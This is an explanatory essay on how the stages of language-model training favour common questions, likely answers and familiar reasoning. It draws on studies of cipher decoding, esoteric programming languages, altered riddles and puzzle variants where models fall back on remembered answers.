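# How training on human feedback and likely text favours familiar questions and reasoning

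## What the training stages are and what counts as familiar

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn first to predict text and then to produce answers that people or automatic graders score highly. One claim is that this training favours what is already common. On that view, a model handles a common question better than an equally hard one that is rarely asked, and it drifts towards the answers, arguments and writing style that are common in its training data.

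Nobody can simply read such a tendency off the network, which consists of billions of numbers. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, recommend starting from the training objective. People wrote the objective, so they understand it well and can reason from it to the behaviour it will probably produce. However, a modern assistant has been trained on several objectives, one after another, and they may favour different behaviour.

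### From predicting text to checking answers

Training begins with a very large amount of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI that is a convenient example because its data and intermediate versions are all public. The first stage of training used as many as 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from sources including crawled web data and scientific PDFs. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This procedure rewards true statements only to the extent that the text happens to be true, and it does not reward a statement for answering a question.

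The result is a base model, which has learned only to predict text. If asked for the capital of France, it may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy instead of answering, because it is extending a list (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

(A recent base model is also less raw than the name suggests. After the main run, Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on another 100 billion tokens that they had picked to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and they deliberately mixed in instructions and worked reasoning. Anyone who treats a base model as a sample of what web text alone would produce should keep this in mind.)

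Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to answer prompts by imitating an example answer to each one. As before, the model scores better when it gives a higher probability to the next token of the example. Lambert explains that developers usually leave the prompt out of the scoring, so the model learns to write replies but doesn't practise writing questions.

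What counts as "common" depends a good deal on who wrote the example answers. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, was trained on about 10,000 of them, most written by people. The version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering was trained on about 2.3 million, which came from two other language models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*). A phrase or a way of setting out a proof can be common in that data because those two models produce it often, even if people rarely use it.

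Preference training comes next in the standard order. Each item of data is a prompt, two answers to it, and a verdict on which answer is better. Developers can use these verdicts in two ways:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model, which learns from the comparisons to give any answer a score. The assistant then writes answers of its own, and training shifts it towards the ones that score well. A further term in the objective, the KL penalty, charges it for drifting too far from the reference model, the earlier version from which this stage set out.
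- In direct preference optimization (DPO), they do without the separate reward model. *WildTrace* (2026) describes the data as triplets of a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

Either way, an answer earns reward for being the one a rater would pick. Raters may well care about truth, but they may also favour the more predictable of two equally good answers, which researchers call typicality bias. The rater can also be a model. For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning, some of the verdicts came from a GPT model.

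This stage produces the recognisable assistant, which is warm and orderly and often uses lists. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to measure, but he objects to people calling it "just style" because presentation affects how well a reader takes in information.

The last of the four stages is reinforcement learning on checkable answers, often abbreviated RLVR. It uses a set of prompts and a program that can verify answers, for instance by running unit tests on code or comparing a number with the known solution. The model has no example answer to imitate. Instead, it writes several attempts at each problem, the program marks them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *WildTrace* describes a widely used method called GRPO, which scores each attempt relative to the others in its group. Suppose two attempts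 out of eight pass, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The average reward is 0.25, so in the simplest version of the method the two passes get +0.75 each and the six failures get −0.25 each. If all eight fail, every attempt equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. When the training works, the model reaches verified answers more reliably.

When a program marks only the final answer, a bizarre proof gets the same reward as a textbook one if both reach the correct answer. But the model must write the bizarre proof before it can be rewarded for it. *Select and Improve* (2026) compares the objectives of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning adds up the log-probabilities of answers in a dataset, while reinforcement learning averages the reward over answers that the model itself produces. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore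 move a model towards an answer it would almost never have written, whereas reinforcement learning can only use the model's own attempts.

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on this kind of training, says that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference training teaches taste, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers teaches judgement. This is a good mnemonic but a little too simple. The reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 also included general chat, where no program can check whether a reply is right. Ettinger and colleagues trained another line of Olmo 3 by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without first training it on example answers or preference pairs. Some 2026 recipes first train a set of specialist models and then train a single model to combine their skills; Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek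 V4. Models described as "after post-training" can therefore have been trained in quite different ways, and a finding about one recipe may not apply to another.

Researchers also disagree about which stage shapes a model most. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) based their predictions on next-word prediction alone. They acknowledged the later training but set it aside because next-word prediction was much the longer phase. It often still is. The larger Olmo 3 reasoning model took roughly 56 days to train, about 47 of them for the base model. Lambert, however, reports that developers have greatly increased the computing they use for post-training since DeepSeek-R1, when it took up only about 5% of that model's computing. Training time also seems a poor guide to influence, because the late stages act directly on the answers that users see.

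### Probability and surprise

A language model gives a probability to any text, including text that it would never write. To find it, one takes the probability of each token given everything before it, and multiplies:

P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

The product soon becomes too small to handle, so researchers work with logarithms. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. A token with probability 1 has zero surprise, and a token with probability 1/8 has a surprise of ln 8, or about 2.08 nats. Nats are the units for natural logarithms; in base 2, the same surprise is 3 bits. A text of three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4 has probability 1/64, so its total surprise is about 4.16 nats, an average of 1.39 nats per token. Predictable text has low surprise, and the first stage of training adjusts the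 model to lower the surprise of its training data.

Averaging log probability over tokens makes it possible to compare a short answer with a long one, since an extra token can never raise the probability of the whole answer. But a small difference in the average can mean a large difference in total probability. If two answers of 200 tokens differ by only 0.1 nats per token, the total gap is 20 nats, and a model that samples from its own probabilities would write the more probable one about 485 million times as often as the other.

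That figure concerns two exact strings of words. An opinion can be worded in a vast number of ways, and its probability is the sum over all of them, so an opinion may be quite likely even though each wording is extremely improbable. Surprise also depends on the model and the preceding text. For example, a sentence about tram brakes is much less surprising after a paragraph on trams than in the middle of a recipe. Surprise doesn't measure quality either, since original text and gibberish both tend to be more surprising than cliché.

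### Four meanings of "familiar"

McCoy and colleagues distinguish the probability of the task (how likely a random piece of text is to contain an example of it), of the particular input, and of the correct output. These distinctions work well for their material, mostly small exercises with one right answer, such as decoding a cipher or counting letters. For open-ended questions, it helps to consider separately how familiar the question, the answer, the reasoning and the style are.

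Two questions serve as examples. The first is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people and a bystander can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Philippa Foot introduced the problem in 1967, Judith Jarvis Thomson later named it, and philosophers have argued about it since. The second is whether a mind that runs as software and an exact copy of it should each have a vote.

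Very few people have written about copied minds. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, a forum post, calls their moral status largely neglected, and another post, *Ideas wanted*, asks what should happen to one person, one vote once people can be copied repeatedly. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman have explored the subject furthest. A footnote to *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) leaves open whether an exact copy is a new person or a further instance of the old one. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively suggests that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. It also suggests that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the making of such minds.

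**A common question** is one whose kind turns up often in the training text. The trolley problem is common, for example, while the question about the voting copies is rare. A common question can still have rare wording, as in a trolley problem about a runaway cheese wheel and six hikers.

**A likely answer** is one to which the model assigns a high probability given the question. A rare question can have a likely answer. For example, a reply that the copies raise deep issues of identity and fairness, on which thoughtful people disagree, would probably have a very low loss in nats per token, because the same sentence fits many other questions.

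**A common pattern of reasoning** is a familiar sequence of steps, whatever the subject. For the trolley, one weighs five deaths against one and then asks whether killing differs from letting die. For the copies, the obvious step is to compare them with identical twins, who get a vote each. But twins lead separate lives and can disagree, and they can't be mass-produced just before an election. A less common approach starts from the purpose of a vote. If votes protect interests, then doubled experience is a reason for two votes. If votes pool independent judgements, a second ballot from an identical mind adds nothing. If copies are cheap to make, giving each one a vote lets whoever owns the most computers decide the election, so perhaps the copies should share the original's single vote. Patterns of reasoning are the hardest of the four things to measure, because surprise is a property of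 the words, and two arguments can have the same structure but few words in common.

**A common style** is a matter of tone, length and layout. The same verdict on the trolley problem can be written as one blunt sentence or as a list with headings and a gentle closing remark. Style affects nearly every token, so it also affects measurements of surprise, whether or not the experimenter intends it to.

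Experiments in this field often measure one of these things but are easily cited as evidence about another. Karouzos and colleagues compared how varied a model's outputs were after each stage of training. For the reasoning models, they removed the reasoning before computing anything, and they state that they measured the diversity of final answers, not of reasoning paths. Their paper therefore does not show that post-training narrows how models *think*. The ciphers and counting exercises of McCoy and colleagues likewise concern questions and answers, so we can learn little directly from them about how a model would argue over the voting copies. McCoy and colleagues also claim that some tasks are harder for a model than others of equal complexity, not that a model is incapable of the harder ones, so a model that solves a very unusual problem does not refute them.

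## How next-word prediction weights questions by frequency

In the first stage of training there is no list of questions to get right. There is a very large amount of text and one number to push down, the average surprise per token, which researchers call the loss. It is possible to split that average by subject. Sort the training text into kinds, such as recipes, Python code, trolley problems and essays about copied minds, and the loss becomes a weighted sum:

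loss = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃ + …

Here L₁ is the model's average surprise on the first kind of text, and w₁ is that kind's share of all the training tokens. The formula weights each kind of text only by its share, regardless of how important or difficult the text is.

Suppose that discussions of copied minds make up one millionth of the training tokens. (In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, that would be 5.9 million tokens, or several dozen novels.) If the model's loss on them falls by 1 nat per token, it typically gives the token that came next about 2.7 times the probability it gave before. The average loss over the whole corpus falls by only 0.000001 × 1, or one millionth of a nat. If recipes make up 1% of the tokens, an improvement of 0.0001 nats per token on recipes lowers the average loss by the same amount, even though it raises the probability of each recipe token by only about one part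 in ten thousand, which is too little for a cook to notice.

The weights also apply to each training step, because the step moves the model's parameters in a direction that lowers the whole sum. When recipes and text about copied minds would move a parameter in opposite directions, the recipes usually determine which way it moves. But the effect of each kind of text also depends on how much the model still has to learn from it. Once the model predicts recipes about as well as it can, they hardly affect the parameter, and a kind of text with a tiny weight can determine its direction.

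The frequency weights matter because capacity, data or training time is always limited. Without those limits, a model could minimise each L separately, and the weights would not affect the result. Larger models should therefore learn rarer things from the same text, and there is some evidence that they do.

### Rare questions can use common skills

Kinds of text overlap more than the weighted sum suggests. An essay on whether copied minds should vote uses ordinary English and argues about fairness, identity and elections, which a vast number of other training documents also discuss. So the share of text about copied minds is a poor measure of how much relevant training the model has had.

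Programming languages offer a way to test this, because the same problem can be set in a common language and a rare one. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five leading models 80 short programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than about 11% in any of five esoteric languages, which their inventors deliberately made strange. GitHub, the main public site for code, lists about 685,000 projects under Python, 2,028 under Brainfuck (a language with only eight commands) and 11 under Shakespeare, in which programs read like the script of a play.

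Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that the languages are also hard by design, so rarity may not explain the whole effect. A person who had never programmed would also find Brainfuck much harder than Python.

Results also differ greatly when models can use tools. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave the problems in four of these languages to coding agents that could run and correct their programs before submitting. GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%. On Brainfuck, they often wrote a Python program that printed the Brainfuck code. In one case, Opus wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand and failed the tests, then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500 bytes of output passed them all.

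When the experimenters banned this trick, Opus went from solving 64 of 80 Brainfuck problems to solving 27, and GPT-5.4 went from 79 to 29. Writing the generators in JavaScript or Rust preserved most of the gain, so Python was not essential. The agents had solved the Brainfuck problems largely by working in a more common language.

Not every model can do this. Sharma and colleagues gave weaker agents a written description of the strategy, which barely helped. They then gave them a small library of Python helper code that contained no solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 Brainfuck problems to solving 64, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 4 to 7.

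Rarity also does a bad job of ranking the languages. Whitespace has only 125 projects on GitHub, far fewer than Brainfuck, but Sonnet solved every Whitespace problem and only 15% of the Brainfuck ones. The ease of getting from a familiar skill to the unfamiliar task seems to matter more here than the number of examples. (These agents had an interpreter to show them what their programs did. Nothing comparable exists for an argument about copied voters, so one shouldn't assume that skills transfer as well there.)

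### Why the loss keeps minority answers

A second limit on the frequency argument comes from the logarithm in the loss. Suppose that 99% of the texts that take up some question give answer A and 1% give answer B. If a model gives A and B the probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, its average surprise at the choice is

−0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.056 nats.

No other pair of probabilities gives a lower average surprise. If the model gives B a probability of one in a million, its average surprise rises to about 0.138 nats, more than double the minimum. If it gives B zero probability, the loss becomes infinite the first time B appears.

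More generally, training on likelihood minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from those in the data. A model scores best when it matches the data, including the unusual parts. A hundred answers to the question, sampled from such a model's probabilities, should include answer B about once.

This proportion depends on how writers on that particular question divide. If a quarter of the few people who have written about copied minds start from the purpose of a vote, an ideal predictor would do so a quarter of the time. The rarity of writing on the subject doesn't by itself make an unusual argument about it less likely.

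Post-training and the rule for picking tokens can both still hide the minority answer. Post-training often reduces the variety of the model's answers. A program that always takes the most probable token will choose A every time, even though the model gives B a 1% probability.

### How filters change the shares

Developers don't train on the web as they find it. They typically start from a crawl and discard most of it, and this changes the weights. If r is the fraction of a kind of text that survives a filter, and R is the fraction of all text that survives, then

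new share = old share × r / R.

Suppose a filter keeps 10% of all tokens. If it keeps all of one kind of text, that kind's share of the training data grows tenfold, while a kind of which it keeps only 1% shrinks to a tenth of its original share. If the two kinds were equally common before filtering, the first is a hundred times as common as the second afterwards.

Many filters select documents that resemble chosen examples. One of them, DCLM-Baseline, is a simple classifier trained to distinguish ordinary web pages from two sets of good examples. One set came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and the other from OpenHermes-2.5, a collection of instructions and answers. The classifier rates a page as high quality if it resembles these examples. Other filters score a document by how improbable it is under another model, or by how closely it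 matches a chosen source.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that makes the target explicit. The method, benchmark-targeted ranking or BETR, starts from the practice questions that accompany standard benchmarks:

- An embedding model turns the benchmark questions and a sample of 10 million web documents into lists of numbers, such that similar texts get similar lists.
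- Each benchmark question ranks the sampled documents by similarity, and a document's score depends on the best rank that any question gives it. One close match is enough.
- A fast classifier learns to predict which documents score well, and the researchers use it to pick the top 10% of the full collection.

The researchers trained more than 500 models to measure the effect. To reach the same performance on ten target benchmarks, models trained with BETR needed 35–55% of the computing required with the best existing filters, and about a fifth of that required with no filter. In a larger run, with a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score on those benchmarks was 66.5 with BETR, 64.8 with DCLM-Baseline and 63.3 without filtering.

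The same model did worse on a set of other benchmarks, scoring 44.2 against the DCLM-Baseline model's 46.3. The narrowing was much greater when the researchers matched the data to a single test. A model trained on data matched to HellaSwag, which tests choosing a sensible continuation of an everyday scene, got 28.7% on the multiple-choice exam questions of MMLU, where guessing gets 25%. A model of the same size trained on data matched to MMLU got 53.0%.

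A broader target avoided most of this. When the researchers used BETR to target 39 other benchmarks, the model scored 65.0 on the original ten, slightly above DCLM-Baseline. Larger models also did best with gentler filters. The best setting kept 3% of the data for a small training run and 30% for a run with a thousand times the computing, so filtering may narrow the biggest models less than these experiments suggest. Still, benchmarks contain only questions that somebody thought worth asking and could mark. Matching the data to benchmarks raises the share of text that resembles those questions, and a question outside every benchmark benefits only if it resembles one of them.

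Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off when they ran BETR in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*. It raised scores on seven target tasks but lowered the average on four others. Their own filter, which matches word frequencies, generally raised the target scores more and kept scores on the other four close to those from randomly selected documents, so whether other tasks suffer depends on the filter.

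### Does frequency predict accuracy?

The idea that next-word prediction weights questions by frequency is several years old. Kim and colleagues cite a 2022 paper on numerical reasoning by Razeghi, Logan, Gardner and Singh, which linked a model's accuracy to how often a problem's terms appeared in the model's training text. Such studies examined finished models, so it was hard to separate the effect of the training text from other differences between models.

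Kim and colleagues got round this by training models from scratch on four collections of text while keeping the recipe fixed. For each collection and each benchmark they computed

−Σ Q(w) log P(w),

where Q(w) is how common a word is in the benchmark and P(w) is how common it is in the training text. This is the average surprise that the benchmark's words would cause someone who knew nothing except the word counts of the training text. It ignores word order altogether. Even so, for models with 3.36 billion parameters, it put three collections in the correct order of accuracy on all eight benchmarks that the researchers charted. FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, did best on science questions, while the older C4 did best on everyday scenes.

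Part of this comes from how such tests are scored. The model's "answer" is the option it assigns the highest probability, so familiarity with the vocabulary helps directly. The measure also failed to rank the collections on grammar, arithmetic and tests in other languages. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the effect persists after post-training.

The relationship is easier to see with individual facts. *NanoKnow* (2026) takes a set of factual questions and counts how many documents in the training data of nanochat, a small open model, contain each answer. The model's accuracy was more than twice as high for answers found in over fifty documents as for those found in one to five. Accuracy also tended to rise with frequency when the model was given supporting text and didn't have to rely on memory.

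*The Shared Word* (2026) tests a wider range of models, in 27 set-ups, on Dutch word puzzles that give three clues to one answer. The best predictor of success was how common the answer was in Dutch news text, with a rank correlation of 0.45 (0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match in rank order). The frequency of the rarest clue hardly mattered. But common words may also be easier for people to think of, so this correlation can't establish that training frequency is the cause.

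In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closer to identifying a cause, because they changed the training data and observed the effect. They asked the language model questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is about fifteen times the size of France, but the training text they drew on mentions France about three times as often. At many points during training, they fitted a simple statistical model to find what best explained the language model's choices.

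Early on, the language model tended to pick whichever name it had seen more often. Later, it went by position, favouring either the first or the last name in the question. Only after that, if at all, did it start to pick the right answer. (Going by frequency isn't stupid, since larger countries do get more mentions. But OLMo-2 32B, a much larger model from the same family as Olmo 3, started out this way on eight of nine tasks that asked for the *smaller* item, where it usually gives the wrong answer.)

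For small models with 163 million parameters, the researchers mixed in sentences that stated correct comparisons, and varied their share of a fixed total of 1.1 billion tokens. At 0.01%, the models never learned to compare. At 0.1%, they began to after about 2,500 training steps, and at 1% within the first 1,000. This looks more like a threshold than a smooth weighting. It fits the weighted sum fairly well, though: below some share, learning the task lowers the loss too little to displace a shortcut that already works. (A smaller share of a fixed total also means fewer examples, so the experiment can't say which of the two matters.)

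Making the number of mentions more even weakened the early reliance on frequency. To do this, the researchers had to choose different documents, which may have changed the data in other ways.

There is also evidence that larger models can learn rarer things. The 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2 never learned to compare the areas of countries from natural text, while the 13-billion version began to after about a trillion tokens and the 32-billion version after about 400 billion. Scale didn't remove the early habit, however, and the small models that did learn the task were still more accurate late in training when the right answer was the more common name.

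### Likely answers win when the model is unsure

Frequency can also affect a model at the moment it answers, whatever it has learned about the task. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. Picking the most probable output for a given input is the same as picking the output with the largest value of

P(output) × P(input | output).

The first factor is the prior probability, or how likely the output is as a piece of text, regardless of the input. The second is how well the input fits that output.

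The main example is rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. Only one message fits a given ciphertext, so a perfect decoder would give every other message a fit of zero, and the prior would make no difference. A real model decodes the cipher only approximately, so it gives some wrong messages a fit slightly above zero.

In a made-up example, the correct message has a fit of 0.9 and a wrong one has a fit of 0.001. If both are equally ordinary English, the model favours the correct message by 900 to 1. But if the correct message is an odd sentence and the wrong one is 10,000 times as likely, the prior outweighs the strong evidence for the correct message, and the model favours the wrong one by about 11 to 1.

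Actual errors often look like this. GPT-4 decoded a message in the rarer rot-12 cipher as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when it meant "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". Altered versions of famous riddles create a similar conflict between the correct answer and a well-known one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a network should behave somewhat as if it worked out a prior and a fit and multiplied them, not that it actually does so.

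To test this, they needed messages that were equally hard to decode but not equally likely. They took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They then had another language model replace some words with unlikely ones of the same length, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Finally, they shuffled the words between the first and last to get "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Anyone who decodes letter by letter will find all three about equally easy.

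GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences in rot-13 and 13% of the shuffled ones. When it reversed a list of words, it was right 97% of the time if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it wasn't. Ku and colleagues report that when GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time for lists of 30 and 17% for lists of 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often.

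The probability of the input mattered less than that of the output, as McCoy and colleagues had predicted. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in rot-13, it got 21% of likely ones right and 11% of unlikely ones. A rare input reduces accuracy only if the model needed practice with that particular input, but a rare output also reduces it whenever the model is unsure, because the model then favours more common outputs. The Dutch puzzles fit the same prediction, since the frequency of the answer mattered and that of the clues hardly did.

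The frequency of the task also affected accuracy. GPT-4 translated sentences into the most common version of Pig Latin with 42% accuracy and into a rare version with 23%. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and found these effects across the models.

Those models are all old now, and they answered without reasoning at length first. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better overall, but its accuracy on shift ciphers, the family that includes rot-13, still ranged from 47% on the least likely messages to 92% on the most likely. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was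 unlikely.

The penalty for rare *tasks* nearly disappeared. For instance, o1 scored 100% when it formed acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when it used the second letters. But it used far more tokens on the second version, and scores that close to 100% leave little room for a difference to show. When the researchers made the sorting tasks harder by giving o1 lists in which every word began with "i", it again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. Reasoning had made the effect smaller, and in some cases o1 used more tokens on the rare task instead of losing accuracy.

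No one appears to have rerun these tests on 2026 models. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tests shift ciphers again, but on older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. It reports that spelling out a strategy in the prompt helped most on the less common shifts, so at least some of the errors on rare shifts came from models failing to apply a procedure they could follow. McCoy and colleagues suggested that a model might avoid the effect by running Python code. The coding agents that wrote Python to produce Brainfuck did something similar, and a current agent could decode rot-12 with a few lines of code. It would be surprising if the 2023 results still held for such an agent, but this is little evidence about questions that no program can answer.

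The Bayesian account also raises the question of how well a model's probabilities predict whether its answers are correct. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, compared the probability and correctness of answers from small Qwen and Olmo models on six benchmarks. Across different questions in the same benchmark, more probable answers were usually more likely to be correct, perhaps only because easy questions get confident answers. Among several answers to the *same* question, there was no consistent relationship. Settings that made a model choose more probable answers didn't reliably make it more accurate. The relationship was stronger where a model was already accurate, so its probabilities are least helpful on the questions it most often gets wrong.

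## When a new question looks like a well-known one

The coding agents that solved Brainfuck problems by writing Python did well because they turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. But a model can also treat a new question as a familiar one that has a different answer. Researchers test for this by changing a detail in a famous riddle or problem so that the usual answer is wrong, then checking whether the model still gives that answer.

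In an old riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, and the listener has to explain how. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. If the riddle is changed so that he leaves on Monday, there is nothing to explain, because Monday is three days after Friday. A model that still brings up a horse named Friday has probably answered the riddle it knows instead of the one it was given.

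### People and models fail on different riddles

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and wrote an altered version of each, with similar wording but no trick. For example, "What do you call a fly without wings?" (a walk) became "What do you call a fly with wings?" (a fly). They gave all 60 items to nine models, ten times each, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. They also gave 100 people six items each to answer on paper, with no time limit.

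| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.8% | 48.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, and about 91% of their errors on these came from looking for a trick. Opus did best on the real riddles but worst on the altered ones, where the smaller Haiku scored twice as high.

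These figures come from fairly lenient scoring. In the researchers' version of the riddle, the cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday. The researchers counted the reply that his horse is called Sunday as correct because it is logically possible. When they accepted only the intended answers, the gap between scores on real and altered riddles was slightly wider.

The comparison with people is less fair than it looks. The models had probably seen many of the riddles in training, whereas the researchers discarded the few answers from people who already knew the riddle. The remaining answers scored 50.5% on the real riddles, which suggests that people had to work them out. The experiment therefore doesn't show how someone who had heard the cowboy riddle many times would do on its twin.

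Fascendini and colleagues also checked how well each model remembered the riddles by giving it the first 40% of a real riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, and all nine models could complete the one about an echo that begins "I speak without a mouth".

The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.43 for the original and by 0.76 for the altered version. A 50% chance of success would become about 59% for the original and 43% for the altered version. This is a correlation, but differences in difficulty don't easily explain it, since an easier riddle should be easier in both versions.

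### The same problem in new wording

A model may get an altered riddle wrong because the familiar wording misled it, or because it can't solve the altered problem in any wording. To distinguish these causes, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, took 97 well-known puzzles, made each one trivial with a small edit, and then rewrote 64 of the trivial ones in a new setting.

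One of the original puzzles has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, and proving it takes some thought. The trivial version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and they all turn maroon. In the rewritten version, football fans switch teams whenever they meet a rival, and two of the three teams again start with equal numbers.

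GPT-4o solved 75.3% of the original puzzles and only 19.6% of the trivial ones. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, fell from 87.6% to 74.2%. On the 64 puzzles with a rewritten version, all nine models tested did better on the rewritten problems than on the trivial ones with the familiar wording. GPT-4o's score rose from 33% to 52%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 53% to 70%. The models could therefore solve some of these problems when the wording didn't resemble the famous puzzle.

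When the stock answer is right, unfamiliar wording lowers accuracy instead. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) disguised well-known probability paradoxes without changing the underlying mathematics. The models solved nearly all the classic versions, but their accuracy fell by more than 20% on average on the disguised ones. Some of the stronger models recognised the original anyway, so the true effect may be larger. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that models partly rely on recall, since familiar wording raised accuracy when the remembered answer fit and lowered it when it didn't.

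Avena and colleagues also included a problem in which the usual answer is wrong. In the classic Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors and the player picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that doesn't hide it, and the player does best to switch. In the new version, the player wants one particular sheep, a "golden" one that the host can't tell from the ordinary sheep. The host opens one of the other doors at random from those that hide a sheep, and the ordinary sheep appears. There are three cases:

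- The player picked the golden sheep (probability 1/3). The host had to show the ordinary one, so this case keeps its full 1/3.
- The player picked the car (probability 1/3). The host could have shown either sheep and would show the ordinary one half the time, which leaves 1/6.
- The player picked the ordinary sheep. The host would have shown the golden one, so what happened rules this case out.

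The chance that the golden sheep is behind the player's own door is therefore (1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3. The player should stay, but several models answered "switch".

### Does reasoning at length help?

The evidence is mixed on whether models that reason before answering detect the changed detail, and the results depend heavily on which models the researchers compared.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants of them. The leading models solved nearly all the original puzzles. On the variants, o3 scored 59.7% and GPT-4o 29.5%. The gap was smaller between Gemini 2.5 Pro (58.4%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (48.3%), and between Claude Sonnet 4 (54.4%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (46.3%). The paper presents these as comparisons of "thinking" with "non-thinking", but each pair is two different models. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance,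 is newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and may be better for other reasons.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, offer a cleaner comparison, because some of their models can answer with reasoning on or off. Their test set, ReasoningTrap, has 164 items. Of these, 84 are competition mathematics problems with an added or changed condition, and 80 are simplified versions of ten famous puzzles. For the four models with such a switch, the percentages of correct answers were:

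| | Puzzles, reasoning off | Puzzles, reasoning on | AIME problems, reasoning off | AIME problems, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7 | 37.2 | 43.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5 | 38.0 | 42.7 | 20.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 | 65.6 | 52.2 | 46.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 52.8 | 50.7 | 46.7 |

(AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students. Only 34 of the items come from it, so the smaller differences in those columns could easily be chance.)

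Reasoning never helped these four models and sometimes made them much worse. One puzzle changes Fibonacci's famous rabbit-breeding problem by making the rabbits permanently infertile, so their number stays the same. A model gave that answer with reasoning off, but with reasoning on it treated "permanently" as meaning "temporarily" and worked out the usual Fibonacci sequence.

Jang and colleagues also measured whether each paragraph of reasoning was closer to the solution of the original problem or of the altered one. When a reasoning model got a wrong answer, its reasoning tended to drift further towards the original solution as it went on. When they cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning short after 2,000 tokens, its accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 29.6% to 51.5%, but its accuracy on the unaltered ones fell from 72.8% to 28.7%. The altered problems evidently needed much less reasoning,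 and the extra reasoning gave the model more opportunity to return to the familiar problem.

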